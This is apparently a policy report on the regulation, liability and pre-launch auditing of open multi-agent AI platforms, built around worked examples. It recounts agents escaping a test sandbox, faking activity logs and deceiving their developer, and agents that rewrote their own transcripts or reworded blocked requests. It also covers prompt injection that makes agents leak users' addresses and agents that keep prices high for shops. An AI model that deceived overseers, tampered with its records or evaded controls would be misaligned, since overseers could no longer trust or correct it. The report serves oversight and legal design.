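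American state law is clearer about internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers weakened this part of the bill by making the assessments confidential instead of public and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. When the July attack happened, OpenAI was therefore already required to assess and summarize these risks, but not to isolate a test properly.

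The duty to report is much narrower. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that three of the four kinds of reportable incident in California, New York and Illinois require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

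Arnold and Llerena wrote soon after OpenAI's first disclosure and were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that METR later found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The condition about catastrophic risk is still hard to meet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. That claim seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

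Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether these conditions apply, although a report is meant to start one. OpenAI now agrees the law should be tougher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The victim of such an attack can have clearer duties than the attacker. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that European data protection law requires an organization to report a personal data breach, whoever or whatever caused it, if feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. EU cybersecurity rules require the organizations they cover to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

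Criminal law is poorly suited to holding developers responsible for what their agents do. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns that current law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). British law raises the same difficulty because even its offense of reckless damage to a computer, as HSF Kramer reads it, requires a person who knowingly does something unauthorized.

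A claim for negligence would be easier to bring. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) sets out the American rules on principals, the people or companies for whom agents act. A principal is liable for harm its agent does with its authority. It is also liable for foreseeable harm caused by its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. These rules concern human agents, but a court could apply the rule on carelessness to OpenAI by analogy. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages in June, and the company owned the models, the test and most of the evidence. It would also be easier to identify as a defendant than anyone in the other four cases.

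### A price that nobody agreed on

The two shops have nothing to report. Each holds its own agent's logs, and the customers bear the loss. If competition would have brought the kettle's price down to €50, 20,000 buyers a month overpay by €200,000 in total. Each buyer loses only €10 and will probably never know it.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Removing this defense is of limited help, because the shops don't need a defense until somebody can show that they broke a rule.

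American regulators have challenged this kind of pricing before. The Federal Trade Commission may act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, and it once did so against the makers of a petrol additive whose practices made it easy to match each other's prices. A federal appeals court overturned the Commission's order in 1984 because the Commission had shown neither an anticompetitive purpose nor the absence of an independent business reason. A shop that uses pricing software to save staff time has such a reason.

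In Britain, by contrast, the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and, if some feature of it harms competition, order companies to change their conduct even if none of them has broken the law. Germany's cartel office gained a similar power in 2023. In both countries the regulated unit is in effect the market, which is about as close as existing law comes to regulating an agent ecosystem. But a British investigation can take 18 months or more, and it doesn't refund the customers.

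### An instruction that spreads

Several rules apply to the message about home addresses, but each covers only part of the harm. Suppose the instruction reaches 31,000 of 100,000 agents, as in the earlier calculation, and that 40 companies made them. Each company that controls the leaked data must report its own breach. Data protection authorities might receive 40 reports of modest leaks, and no company would have to explain that a single post caused them all.

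The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report an exploited flaw within 24 hours of learning about it. Following instructions in a stranger's post could count as a flaw in an agent, though its manufacturer might argue that the agent is meant to read posts.

The Digital Services Act requires the operator to remove the post once it knows the post is illegal, but removal does not withdraw the instruction from agents that have already accepted it. No rule requires an operator with fewer than 45 million users in the EU to assess that risk beforehand.

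Operators may soon have a stronger right to keep agents out. In March 2026 an American court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but Amazon had not. PYMNTS reports that the case has gone to a federal appeals court. Even with a stronger right to exclude agents, operators would not have to use it, and a site that earns money from agents' visits has little reason to.

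Evidence about the spread would be scattered, since the post is on the platform's servers and an agent's response may be in its maker's logs. The agent's owner has a problem similar to that of a company whose supplier suffers a breach. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, asks what such a company should preserve, using the case of a comparable attack on ordinary software. In May 2026, somebody used the trusted release system of TanStack, an open-source library, to publish 84 malicious versions of its packages, and the attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices.

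People whose addresses leaked can claim compensation under EU data protection law, but a company escapes liability if it proves it was in no way responsible. The person who wrote the post is the obvious defendant, but they might not be found.

### A buying rush without a defect

Suppose a cold week is coming and 200 household agents buy heaters. Shops' stock counts fall, so 600 more agents buy early, and then another 1,800. All 2,600 heaters are sold, while 5,000 agents are still looking for one. Some households pay a reseller double, and an elderly man who can't get a heater falls ill.

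Contract law lets most of the agents' payments stand. In nearly every American state, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Consumers in the EU can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, so households could return heaters they didn't need, and the shops would bear the loss. A household that bought from a private reseller has no such right.

A claim over the man's illness would probably rely on product liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it should make claims over defective AI software easier, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The directive treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence, but the claimant must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them.

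Damage means death or injury, harm to private property, or the loss of data that the claimant doesn't use for work. It does not include overpaying, so the man who fell ill is the only person in this example who might have a claim.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it, including through a connection. A lawyer could therefore argue that a shopping agent is defective if it has no safeguard against joining a rush to buy. This argument is reasonable for agents that exchange messages but weak for agents that only read the same stock count, because strangers' agents visiting one website are hardly products that people use together.

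Causation is even harder to prove. If any one of the 2,600 agents had not bought a heater, one of the 5,000 waiting agents would have bought it, and the man would still have gone without. No single agent made the difference. The directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant must show that the defect or link is at least likely. Complete logs would weaken the claim by showing that every agent worked properly.

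American tort law leads to a similar result. In many states, a person who alleges a bad design must describe a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk, such as an agent that waits a random time before it buys. But changing one agent in this way would not have left a heater for the man. American courts are also reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and one of them, nobody knew which, hit a third man in the eye. California's highest court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. But unlike the hunters, none of the heater buyers had been negligent.

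According to Stanciuc, Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. This stricter liability would not change much, because the man would presumably still have to trace his illness to a particular developer's agent.

### Many small agents

The law can deal fairly easily with one agent that has one owner. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The gym can trace this to the man because it can see who took the place.

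Suppose instead that 30,000 people's agents each check a clinic's booking site every six seconds. The site receives 5,000 requests a second and fails, so patients miss appointments. All the agents run on a free model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. That is half the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk and a twentieth of the American threshold.

Below the European threshold, the Act exempts open-source models from most documentation duties, though their providers must still respect copyright and summarize the training data. The Commission may designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of registered users, but people who download a model's weights usually don't have to register. Designation also wouldn't give the developer control over downloaded copies. EuroProspects doubts that regulators have the tools to check whether open-source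 providers' documentation is true.

The Product Liability Directive excludes free open-source software that its makers supply outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for that product. This partly answers Axios's question of who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model and the agent harms another company. The directive makes the business liable before any volunteers who made the model. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so the injured company would have to rely on national negligence law.

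The clinic in the example would have even less success. If it lost €60,000, each owner's share would be €2, and the clinic would have to identify 30,000 households from its traffic logs. In 1980 California's highest court let a patient seek damages from drug makers in proportion to their market shares, because they had all sold the same drug and the patient couldn't tell whose product had caused the harm. Agents on the same model can behave very differently, depending on their instructions and tools, so a court would have trouble treating them as one product.

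Ordinary negligence law requires each owner to take reasonable care, but an owner whose agent sends ten requests a minute has no way to know about the other 29,999 agents. The clinic could block some of the traffic, as websites already do, but it would risk blocking patients too.

### Whether existing law already fills the gap

Critics of current law often rely on an argument with two premises:

1. Every agent, and every company behind one, can comply with the law while the agents together cause harm.
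2. No legal duty applies to the agents as a group.

The premises show that usually nobody has to examine a combination of agents in advance, but the conclusion that the resulting harm is unregulated goes too far. The price match and the buying rush support the first premise, that agents can cause harm in combination. The second, that nobody has to examine the combination, is true of most agents, but not on a stock exchange, where the venue must monitor everyone's orders, or in a British market investigation. One company's duty of care can also cover what happens when its product interacts with others.

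Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think liability is enough. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that an agent cannot be sued or own property, so the law must trace its acts to a person or company.

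Courts have begun to do this. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). An American court let job applicants sue the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool acted as the employers' agent. Victims may not need to understand the software to prove fault. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

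These examples concern one company's product, and the legal doctrines work less well when agents hand tasks to each other. Srinivasan (2026) considers a case where one company's agent picks a second company's agent during a task, and the second agent then calls a third company's agent. Product law can treat the maker of a finished product as the assembler of its parts, but here no person chose the parts. An employer is liable for an employee whose work it authorized, but nobody authorized this chain of agents. Courts can divide damages among wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each one contributed. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the AI, but it doesn't settle which of them should pay.

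The threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behavior before anything goes wrong. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law has done this in computer security, though he doubts that American courts will hold AI makers liable without proof of negligence. Defenders of new rules underrate this threat when they also argue that liability comes too late. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI*, for example, objects that reactive measures leave users to bear the costs.

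Liability deters companies only if they expect victims to find them. Suppose a safeguard costs a company €1 million and removes a 20% chance of €10 million in damage. The safeguard is worth its price, because it prevents €2 million in expected damage. But if victims can trace the harm to the company only a quarter of the time, the company expects to pay only €500,000 and saves money by leaving the safeguard out. This is especially likely with harms between agents because, as Srinivasan finds, their exchanges usually aren't logged.

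Some companies do have to keep evidence. From December 2027, those that provide or use the high-risk systems in Annex III of the AI Act must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Product Liability Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. More than a dozen American state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the July attack. None of this helps if the records never existed. A shop has to keep the kettle's invoice for the tax authorities, but neither the AI Act nor the directive requires it to keep the messages its agent exchanged with the buyer's agent.

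## Combining regulated units in one law

One law can regulate several units at once. The EU's AI Act does this, as *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, points out. But the Act makes nobody responsible for what happens between agents that belong to different owners. A law could require shops to keep the messages that their agents exchange with other agents, but its drafter would have to decide which shops and messages to cover and how long the messages must be kept.

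### A drafting procedure

A drafter can find such gaps by making six decisions in order. The example here is the post that tells shopping agents to reveal their users' home addresses.

1. Name the harm as an event that an outsider could recognize. "Agents pass on an instruction that none of their owners gave" is usable. "Systemic risk from agents" is not, because nobody could tell when it had happened.
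2. Find out who can prevent the harm most cheaply and who can see it. The platform's operator can limit contacts with one setting, while 40 app makers would each have to change an agent. But only the app makers may be able to see whether their agents obeyed.
3. Choose a trigger that is hard to avoid, such as the number of agents that use the platform.
4. Fix the moment of duty. The limit on contacts must be in place before the agents arrive, but a warning can only follow the post.
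5. Require information to pass between layers. The operator should tell the app makers about the post, and they should report back which agents accepted it.
6. Assign the interactions that nobody owns, in this case to the operator.

Triggers need particular care because companies adapt to them. Drafters can test a trigger by asking how the easiest way to avoid it would affect the harm. An operator could avoid a rule on "platforms" by calling its site a community, which would not reduce the harm. A developer could avoid a compute threshold by using a more efficient training method to build an equally capable model. But an operator that avoided a limit on connected agents by splitting its site into two unconnected halves would also make it harder for an instruction to spread.

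A well-chosen trigger can still fail if the duties it creates take effect too late. If operators had six months to comply after reaching a certain size, Moltbook would have had no duties until well after Meta bought it. The law could instead forbid an operator to grow past that size until its controls are ready.

Companies often don't pass information on to each other. Hacker and Holweg propose extending the AI Act's duty of cooperation to providers of general-purpose models. The supermarket with the hiring agent could then ask the developer how it trained the model.

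### Duties on the orchestration layer

Hacker and Holweg also argue that oversight must shift toward the orchestration layer, because one faulty orchestrator can mislead a whole fleet of agents. They discuss a new legal category for some general-purpose agents. Whoever assembled such an agent would have duties similar to a model provider's, and could address a risk once instead of leaving every customer to handle it.

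But they see "no major urgency" for reform, and none of their six proposals places a duty specifically on whoever runs an orchestration layer. The closest proposal would require people to review autonomous agents in high-risk uses at set minimum intervals. One reason for caution is cost, since many companies that assemble agents are small.

A duty on this layer would help with failures inside one product, such as a search agent and a payment agent that each wait for the other. It would do much less for the rest of the kettle purchase, because the buyer's orchestration layer has no authority over the shop's agent. Nugteren makes the same distinction between agents under one provider's control and agents that interact across company boundaries. Nannini and colleagues conclude that, for some threats, securing each agent is not enough and somebody has to enforce rules where the agents communicate.

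### Identities and registries

Whoever enforces those rules needs to be able to tell agents apart. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in *Back to the Future* that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that runs it. Many people currently give an agent their own password instead. If the man buying the kettle did so, the shop's records would show that he had placed the order himself.

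Many agents also carry access tokens that work for anyone who copies them, as Moltbook's leaked tokens would have. NIST favors credentials that expire quickly and allow only narrow tasks. Some newer methods make an agent prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key.

Identities would let a platform limit owners as well as agents. On Moltbook, the average owner had 88 agents, so a limit of 16 contacts per agent would still have let that owner reach 1,408 others. A public registry, which China plans to create, would also let a victim look up who is behind an agent. In the United States, the intelligence official Doug Cossa has called for digital IDs for agents, but the government has no unified system across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

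The drawbacks include the work of issuing and checking identities, and the loss of anonymity for owners. The benefit is also limited, because an identity shows who is responsible for an agent but not whether the agent is safe. All 31,000 agents that accepted the instruction about home addresses could have had valid identities. NIST admits that companies may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from a person, and that work on tying such agents to their users is at an early stage.

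An identity could also specify what an agent may do. Hacker and Holweg suggest an "authority traffic light", in which an owner picks a standard level of authority, shown to people by a color and to other agents by a digital certificate. A promise beyond that level would not bind the owner. They apply this to Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Under their scheme, the chatbot could have declared that it had no authority to grant discounts. But the customer would then have borne the loss, so the scheme suits dealings between companies' agents better than dealings with consumers.

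### What NIST and Singapore have issued

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a wider program that NIST launched in February 2026. The program supports industry standards, tries to make agent protocols work together, and funds research on identity and security. NIST's own contributions are "voluntary guidelines", which companies can ignore.

The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or expire with its task. The project it describes covers agents that organizations use on systems they control. At least at first, it leaves out outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the agents an open platform has to deal with.

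The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed it with advice in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows that the responsible NIST center has published a summary of the comments and now accepts new ones at any time. But the page still describes the project as "potential". The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples, which would also be voluntary.

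The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence". A presidential order gave AI that name in September, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). Drafters who want to use NIST's definition of an agent should copy the wording into the law, since the agency's terms may change again.

Singapore's framework is broader. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, describes technical and other measures for organizations that deploy agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that the framework applies whether an organization builds its agents or buys them. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework helps a shop control its own agent but makes no one accountable for how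 that agent and a buyer's agent behave together.

Guidance can gain legal force if a law refers to it. Texas's AI law, for example, can protect a company that discovers its own violation if the company substantially follows NIST's AI risk framework.

### Shared logs, incident reports and a supervisor

Hacker and Holweg doubt that agents should log every step, because the records would take enormous amounts of storage and energy. Logging only the contacts between different owners' agents would require much less of both. For each message, a platform could record the sender, the recipient, the time and a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the text). If each side kept its own copy, an investigator could use the fingerprint to check whether either had altered its copy.

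If 100,000 agents each send 1,000 messages a day and each record takes 200 bytes, the log grows by 20 gigabytes a day. A month of records would fit on an ordinary laptop. Storing the messages themselves, at 10 kilobytes each, would take 50 times as much space.

Incident reports would show investigators where to look. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary advice for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends telling affected parties, the government and the public about incidents. Its definition of a "control incident" doesn't require harm to an outsider, and it has a separate category for near misses. OpenAI's agents took over an internal service in June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that would probably have counted as an incident.

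The definition works less well for open platforms. It covers only "uninstructed" actions, and the agencies treat an attacker's hidden instruction as an instruction. It would therefore exclude cases where agents revealed home addresses because of a malicious post. A law on platforms should cover both uninstructed actions and actions caused by hidden instructions. Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. The law could reduce that fear by keeping reports of near misses confidential.

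A supervisor for the whole ecosystem could compare reports from many companies. In the example of the malicious post, it might notice that 40 small data breaches had one cause. In finance, the US Congress created a similar body in 2010, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where regulators look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The council can place a company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, and it did this to four companies. One of them, MetLife, persuaded a court to overturn the decision in 2016, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018.

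A supervisor of agents would face similar lawsuits if it could impose costly duties on companies it selected. It would also have little information to use until platforms kept logs and identified the agents' owners. Legislators could reasonably start by giving an existing regulator the power to collect and compare reports, then decide on stronger powers once they know what the reports contain.

### A specimen clause

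Of these remedies, a contact limit, a log, a stop function and a duty to report could all apply to the operator of a meeting place. A first draft might read:

> The operator of a place where agents of different owners interact may admit more than 10,000 agents a month only if it can stop any of them, limits how many others each can contact, records which agents contact each other, and reports serious incidents within 72 hours.

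The figure of 10,000 is a judgment. It would easily cover Moltbook, which had about 185,000 active agents, and exempt small experiments. The draft counts agents instead of owners because each extra agent can pass on an instruction.

The draft is too broad because it would cover email servers. Many people's agents send email, so a large provider would immediately exceed the 10,000 threshold, and it would have to examine everyone's mail to find out which messages came from agents. Moltbook introduces strangers to each other, whereas an email sender must already have the recipient's address. The clause should therefore apply only to services that let agents both find and contact each other. An instruction could still spread by email through address books, as the ILOVEYOU virus did in 2000. Email providers, through their spam filters, and the makers of email agents would have to deal with that.

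A company's internal agents fall outside the draft because they have one owner. This is reasonable for a bank that runs 50,000 agents, since the bank already answers for all of them. But the clause would not have covered OpenAI's agents in July either. Removing the words "different owners" would not have brought them in, because only about 1,200 agents used the message board. Rules on developers should cover such cases, since a small group of very capable agents can do more damage than a large group of weak ones.

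The word "owner" still needs a definition. Otherwise, a platform could write into its terms that it owns every agent on the site and claim that the clause does not apply. The law should define the owner as whoever the agent acts for, and treat companies under common control as a single owner.

The draft covers too little when agents contact each other directly through a peer-to-peer protocol, because there is no operator. But the agents still need a way to find each other, and somebody often runs a directory for this. The clause should treat such a directory as a service. There is a precedent in copyright law. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the operators of The Pirate Bay could infringe copyright by running an index of files stored on other people's computers. Even with this change, the clause would miss networks whose members share the directory among themselves, as some file-sharing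 networks do.

A stock exchange would probably fall under the draft if enough of its traders used agents. But a limit on contacts makes no sense where any order may match any other, and financial law already requires exchanges to monitor all orders and halt trading when necessary. The clause should exempt only the activity that such a law covers, rather than the whole company, because an exchange might also open a discussion site for agents.

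With these changes, and a duty to warn owners, the clause would read:

> The operator of a service that lets agents of different owners find and contact each other may not admit more than 10,000 agents in any month unless the operator (a) can stop any agent from using the service; (b) limits how many others each agent can contact; (c) records which agents contact each other, and deletes the records after 30 days unless an investigation needs them; and (d) tells the regulator within 72 hours of learning that agents on the service have together caused, or nearly caused, serious harm, and warns the owners of the agents involved. An agent's owner is the person or company it acts for. Companies under common control count as one owner. A directory of agents counts as such a service. This clause does not apply to an activity if another law requires the operator to monitor all participants together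 and to be able to stop any of them.

The clause would not help the customers of two shops whose agents learn to keep the kettle at €60, because the agents can do this just by reading each other's prices. Competition law would still have to deal with such cases.

### Objections to the clause

Companies could object that they already have too many rules. Nannini and colleagues list EU laws besides the AI Act that can apply to an agent's provider, covering data protection, product security, data sharing, online platforms, particular sectors and product liability. If agents leaked home addresses on Moltbook, Meta might have to report the same event to two or three authorities. The law should let one report satisfy all of them. But the duties overlap less than the reports, since none of these laws specifically requires a site of Moltbook's size to limit contacts between agents.

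The clause places no duties on small developers who only build agents, but it could affect small operators. At Moltbook's average of 88 agents per owner, a hobby site would reach 10,000 agents with only 114 owners. But most of the work is technical and needs doing only once. Makers of platform software could include the limit, the log and the stop function as standard features. An operator would have to write a report only after something had gone wrong, though a volunteer would still need to be available when that happened.

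The privacy objection is harder to answer. A list of contacts can reveal a lot even without the messages, for instance if someone's agent contacts a debt adviser and then a divorce lawyer. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for at least six months. To limit the intrusion, the clause requires records to be kept for only 30 days. Operators could also store codes instead of names, and leave the names with whichever company vouches for each agent. A court might still object that the clause covers every agent on the service, including those not suspected of anything.

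Keeping records for a shorter period also loses evidence. Thirty days would have been enough in July, when OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents 12 days after they set up their message board. But its agents posted on the German wiki for two months, so the earliest records would have disappeared before the posting stopped.

Finally, an operator could move abroad. Like the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the clause could apply to any service offered to people in the country, wherever the operator is based. To enforce it, the government could act against local companies the operator depends on. The United States did this with online gambling in 2006, when Congress prohibited gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal bets and had regulators require payment companies to block them. PartyGaming, a large poker company based in Gibraltar, stopped serving American customers,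 but some of its rivals stayed until prosecutors shut them out in 2011. Blocking payments could work against a foreign marketplace where agents buy kettles. A free discussion site has no payments to block, so the government would have to rely on internet providers or on the companies whose models the agents use.

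## Setting the scope of an audit before an open agent platform launches

Somebody has to check that the controls in the specimen clause, such as the contact limit and the stop function, work. One way is a pre-deployment audit, in which an independent party examines the platform before it opens to users.

Most product audits examine a finished product with one maker. For example, a tester can run skin cancer software on a fixed set of photographs and report how many cancers it finds. But outsiders bring most of an open platform's agents and add-ons after it opens. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that before launch, an auditor can inspect code and settings but not how the system behaves in practice. The auditor of an open platform therefore has to examine its rules and controls, and try them on test populations of a stated size and makeup. The findings apply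 only to populations within the range tested.

An audit that checks each part of a platform separately can miss problems in the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a correct finding about one part that leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. The paper is about developers of the most advanced models, but the error is at least as likely on a platform whose parts come from thousands of strangers. Similarly, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes faults that no review of add-ons could catch, such as software that checks an agent's permission only after the agent has acted.

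### A fictional platform

Suppose a company called Concourse is about to open a site where agents buy and sell household goods. Some agents will run on Concourse's servers, and others will connect from the computers of their operators, the people and companies that run them. Concourse expects that in the first six months 3,000 operators will bring 50,000 agents, built on 12 base models and using 4,000 add-ons. Five companies run eight of the models on their own servers, and the other four models have open weights. Concourse will let each agent contact at most 20 others.

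Nobody could test every combination of these parts. The add-ons alone form about 8 million pairs and 10.7 billion groups of three, and the list would be out of date within days. Pairs of models are more manageable, since there are only 78, counting each model paired with itself.

### Five scoping steps

Concourse and the auditor first decide what the audit covers. It should include the servers, the directory of agents, the message system, the marketplace for add-ons and the connection to payment companies. It should also include the staff's internal tools, which agents can use to coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The audit covers the messages that an agent on an operator's own computer sends to Concourse, but not the agent itself.

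Concourse then freezes a version by recording the exact code, settings, models and add-ons that the auditor will test. Otherwise the auditor may test a different version from the one users get. Raising the contact limit from 20 to 30 might take one line of code, but by the earlier calculation it could turn a contained instruction into an outbreak. Brundage and colleagues want every certification to specify which changes would require a new review. Models on other companies' servers are the hardest part to freeze, because their makers may update them without telling Concourse.

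The next two steps are to name who answers for each part and to list what outsiders may change.

| Part | Who answers for it | What outsiders may change |
|---|---|---|
| Message system, directory and limits | A named manager at Concourse | Nothing |
| Agents | Their operators | Instructions, tools, memory and the number of agents |
| Eight models on their makers' servers | The five makers | The makers may replace a version |
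| Four open-weight models | Whoever runs each copy | Operators may fine-tune them or remove safeguards |
| Add-ons | Their publishers, and Concourse for reviewing them | Publishers may submit new add-ons and new versions |
| Interactions between agents | A named manager at Concourse | Which agents meet, and what they exchange |

The last column determines which populations the auditor has to consider. Concourse expects about 17 agents per operator, but Moltbook's owners had 88 on average. At that rate, 3,000 operators would bring 264,000 agents, more than five times the forecast. The auditor might limit the findings to populations of up to 75,000 agents, with at most 70% on one model and at most 5% of operators hostile. Concourse could then cap its population or pay for tests of larger ones. Testing a narrower range makes the audit cheaper, but the platform will outgrow it sooner.

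The final step is to state the harms that the auditor will test for. Brundage and colleagues suggest four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, poor information security, and harm from the way people and AI interact, such as emotional dependence. None of them deals specifically with agents that have different owners, so Concourse's auditor needs a more specific list:

- Agents reveal home addresses because of a message, and pass the message on.
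- Shops' agents keep prices high although no owner told them to.
- Agents react to each other until prices or orders are far from normal.
- Agents on the site together overload or attack an outside service.
- An agent keeps acting after Concourse suspends it, or returns under another name.

The auditor should also list the harms the audit won't cover and explain why. For example, agents might meet on Concourse and then continue their conversation by email, where neither Concourse nor the auditor could see it.

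### Evidence and access

Nannini and colleagues consider an exhaustive inventory the foundation of compliance for an agent's provider. It covers the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Concourse can list every kind of action it will allow agents to take, even though it can't list agents that haven't arrived. China's TC260 guide is a useful source of further checks.

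| Evidence | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Inventories | Models and their versions, add-ons, connected services, permitted kinds of action |
| Permission and identity rules | The rules themselves, and test accounts with which to try to break them |
| Message logs | Records from a closed trial with invited agents, and details of how Concourse stores them |
| Add-on review | Review criteria, the scanners' error rates, samples of accepted and rejected add-ons |
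| A means to suspend agents | A demonstration on running agents, including some in the middle of a payment |
| Incident plan | Names of the people who can stop agents at any hour, and a rehearsal |
| Model makers' cooperation | Fixed versions, notice of changes, safety test results, a contact for emergencies |

The incident plan should specify what evidence is enough to justify stopping the agents. Otherwise, staff may see warning signs and let the agents continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

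Logs deserve the closest attention, because investigators will depend on them after launch. Nian and colleagues list five things that an investigator must be able to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the record is reliable. If Concourse requires an operator's approval for payments above €500 but its logs have no field for approvals, they won't show whether agents obeyed, however many records they contain. Logs can also leave out context. One might show that an agent sent someone's address but omit that Concourse had blocked the first attempt and the agent had reworded it.

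To establish who is responsible for an action, an investigator has to trace it from the operator to the agent, and on to any add-on, tool and outside service the agent used. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a sample log entry that links a use of a tool to a session, a step in the agent's plan and the permission the agent used. With such entries, an investigator could find every payment an agent made after changing its plan.

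An agent should not keep the only record of its own actions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests of three command-line agents that stored their transcripts in files their own tools could modify. Two rewrote their transcripts when run in a mode that bypassed permission checks. All three accepted a forged record as a message from the user when they resumed work. Concourse should therefore record messages and payments on its own servers, where agents can't reach the files.

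Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering in four steps. At the first, anyone with access can alter a record unnoticed. The second is an append-only log, in which nobody can delete or reorder entries. The third is a hash-chained log, in which each entry also contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an entry breaks the links after it. At the fourth, digital signatures let an outsider verify the records without relying on the original system. Concourse could still rebuild the chain and sign a false version, so it should send the latest code to an outside party every day.

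These protections need not slow the site much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and keeps tamper-evident records. Shoppers would not notice that delay, but it would be far too long for the fastest share trading.

### When somebody refuses access

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. For example, if Concourse refused to let the auditor test its stop function, the auditor should assume the function doesn't work. This is fair because Concourse controls the evidence and can avoid the finding by cooperating.

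Penalizing Concourse is less fair when a model maker refuses to share information with the auditor. The maker is not the auditor's client and may worry that its secrets will reach a customer or a competitor. It could show documents to one member of the audit team on its own premises, or share an outside evaluation it has already commissioned. If it refuses both, the auditor can test the model through ordinary paid access, and Concourse can bar agents built on that model from making payments.

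Cooperation matters less for the open-weight models, because the auditor can run them directly and remove their safeguards to see what a hostile operator could do.

A restriction on one model is harder to enforce when agents connect from outside. Concourse may not see which model such an agent uses, and the operator could lie about it. Unless Concourse can verify the model, the auditor should assume that some agents run on the least safe model available.

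The auditor should report separately which controls failed and which the auditor could not assess. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which covers audits of very large online platforms, similarly requires auditors who can't reach a reliable conclusion to explain why. It also requires platforms to give auditors access to relevant subcontractors. Concourse could prepare to provide such access by putting audit rights into its contracts with model makers, but it has no contract with the model maker when an operator buys access to a model directly.

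### How much assurance to require

Audits differ in how far a reader can rely on them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; outside access to one system and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
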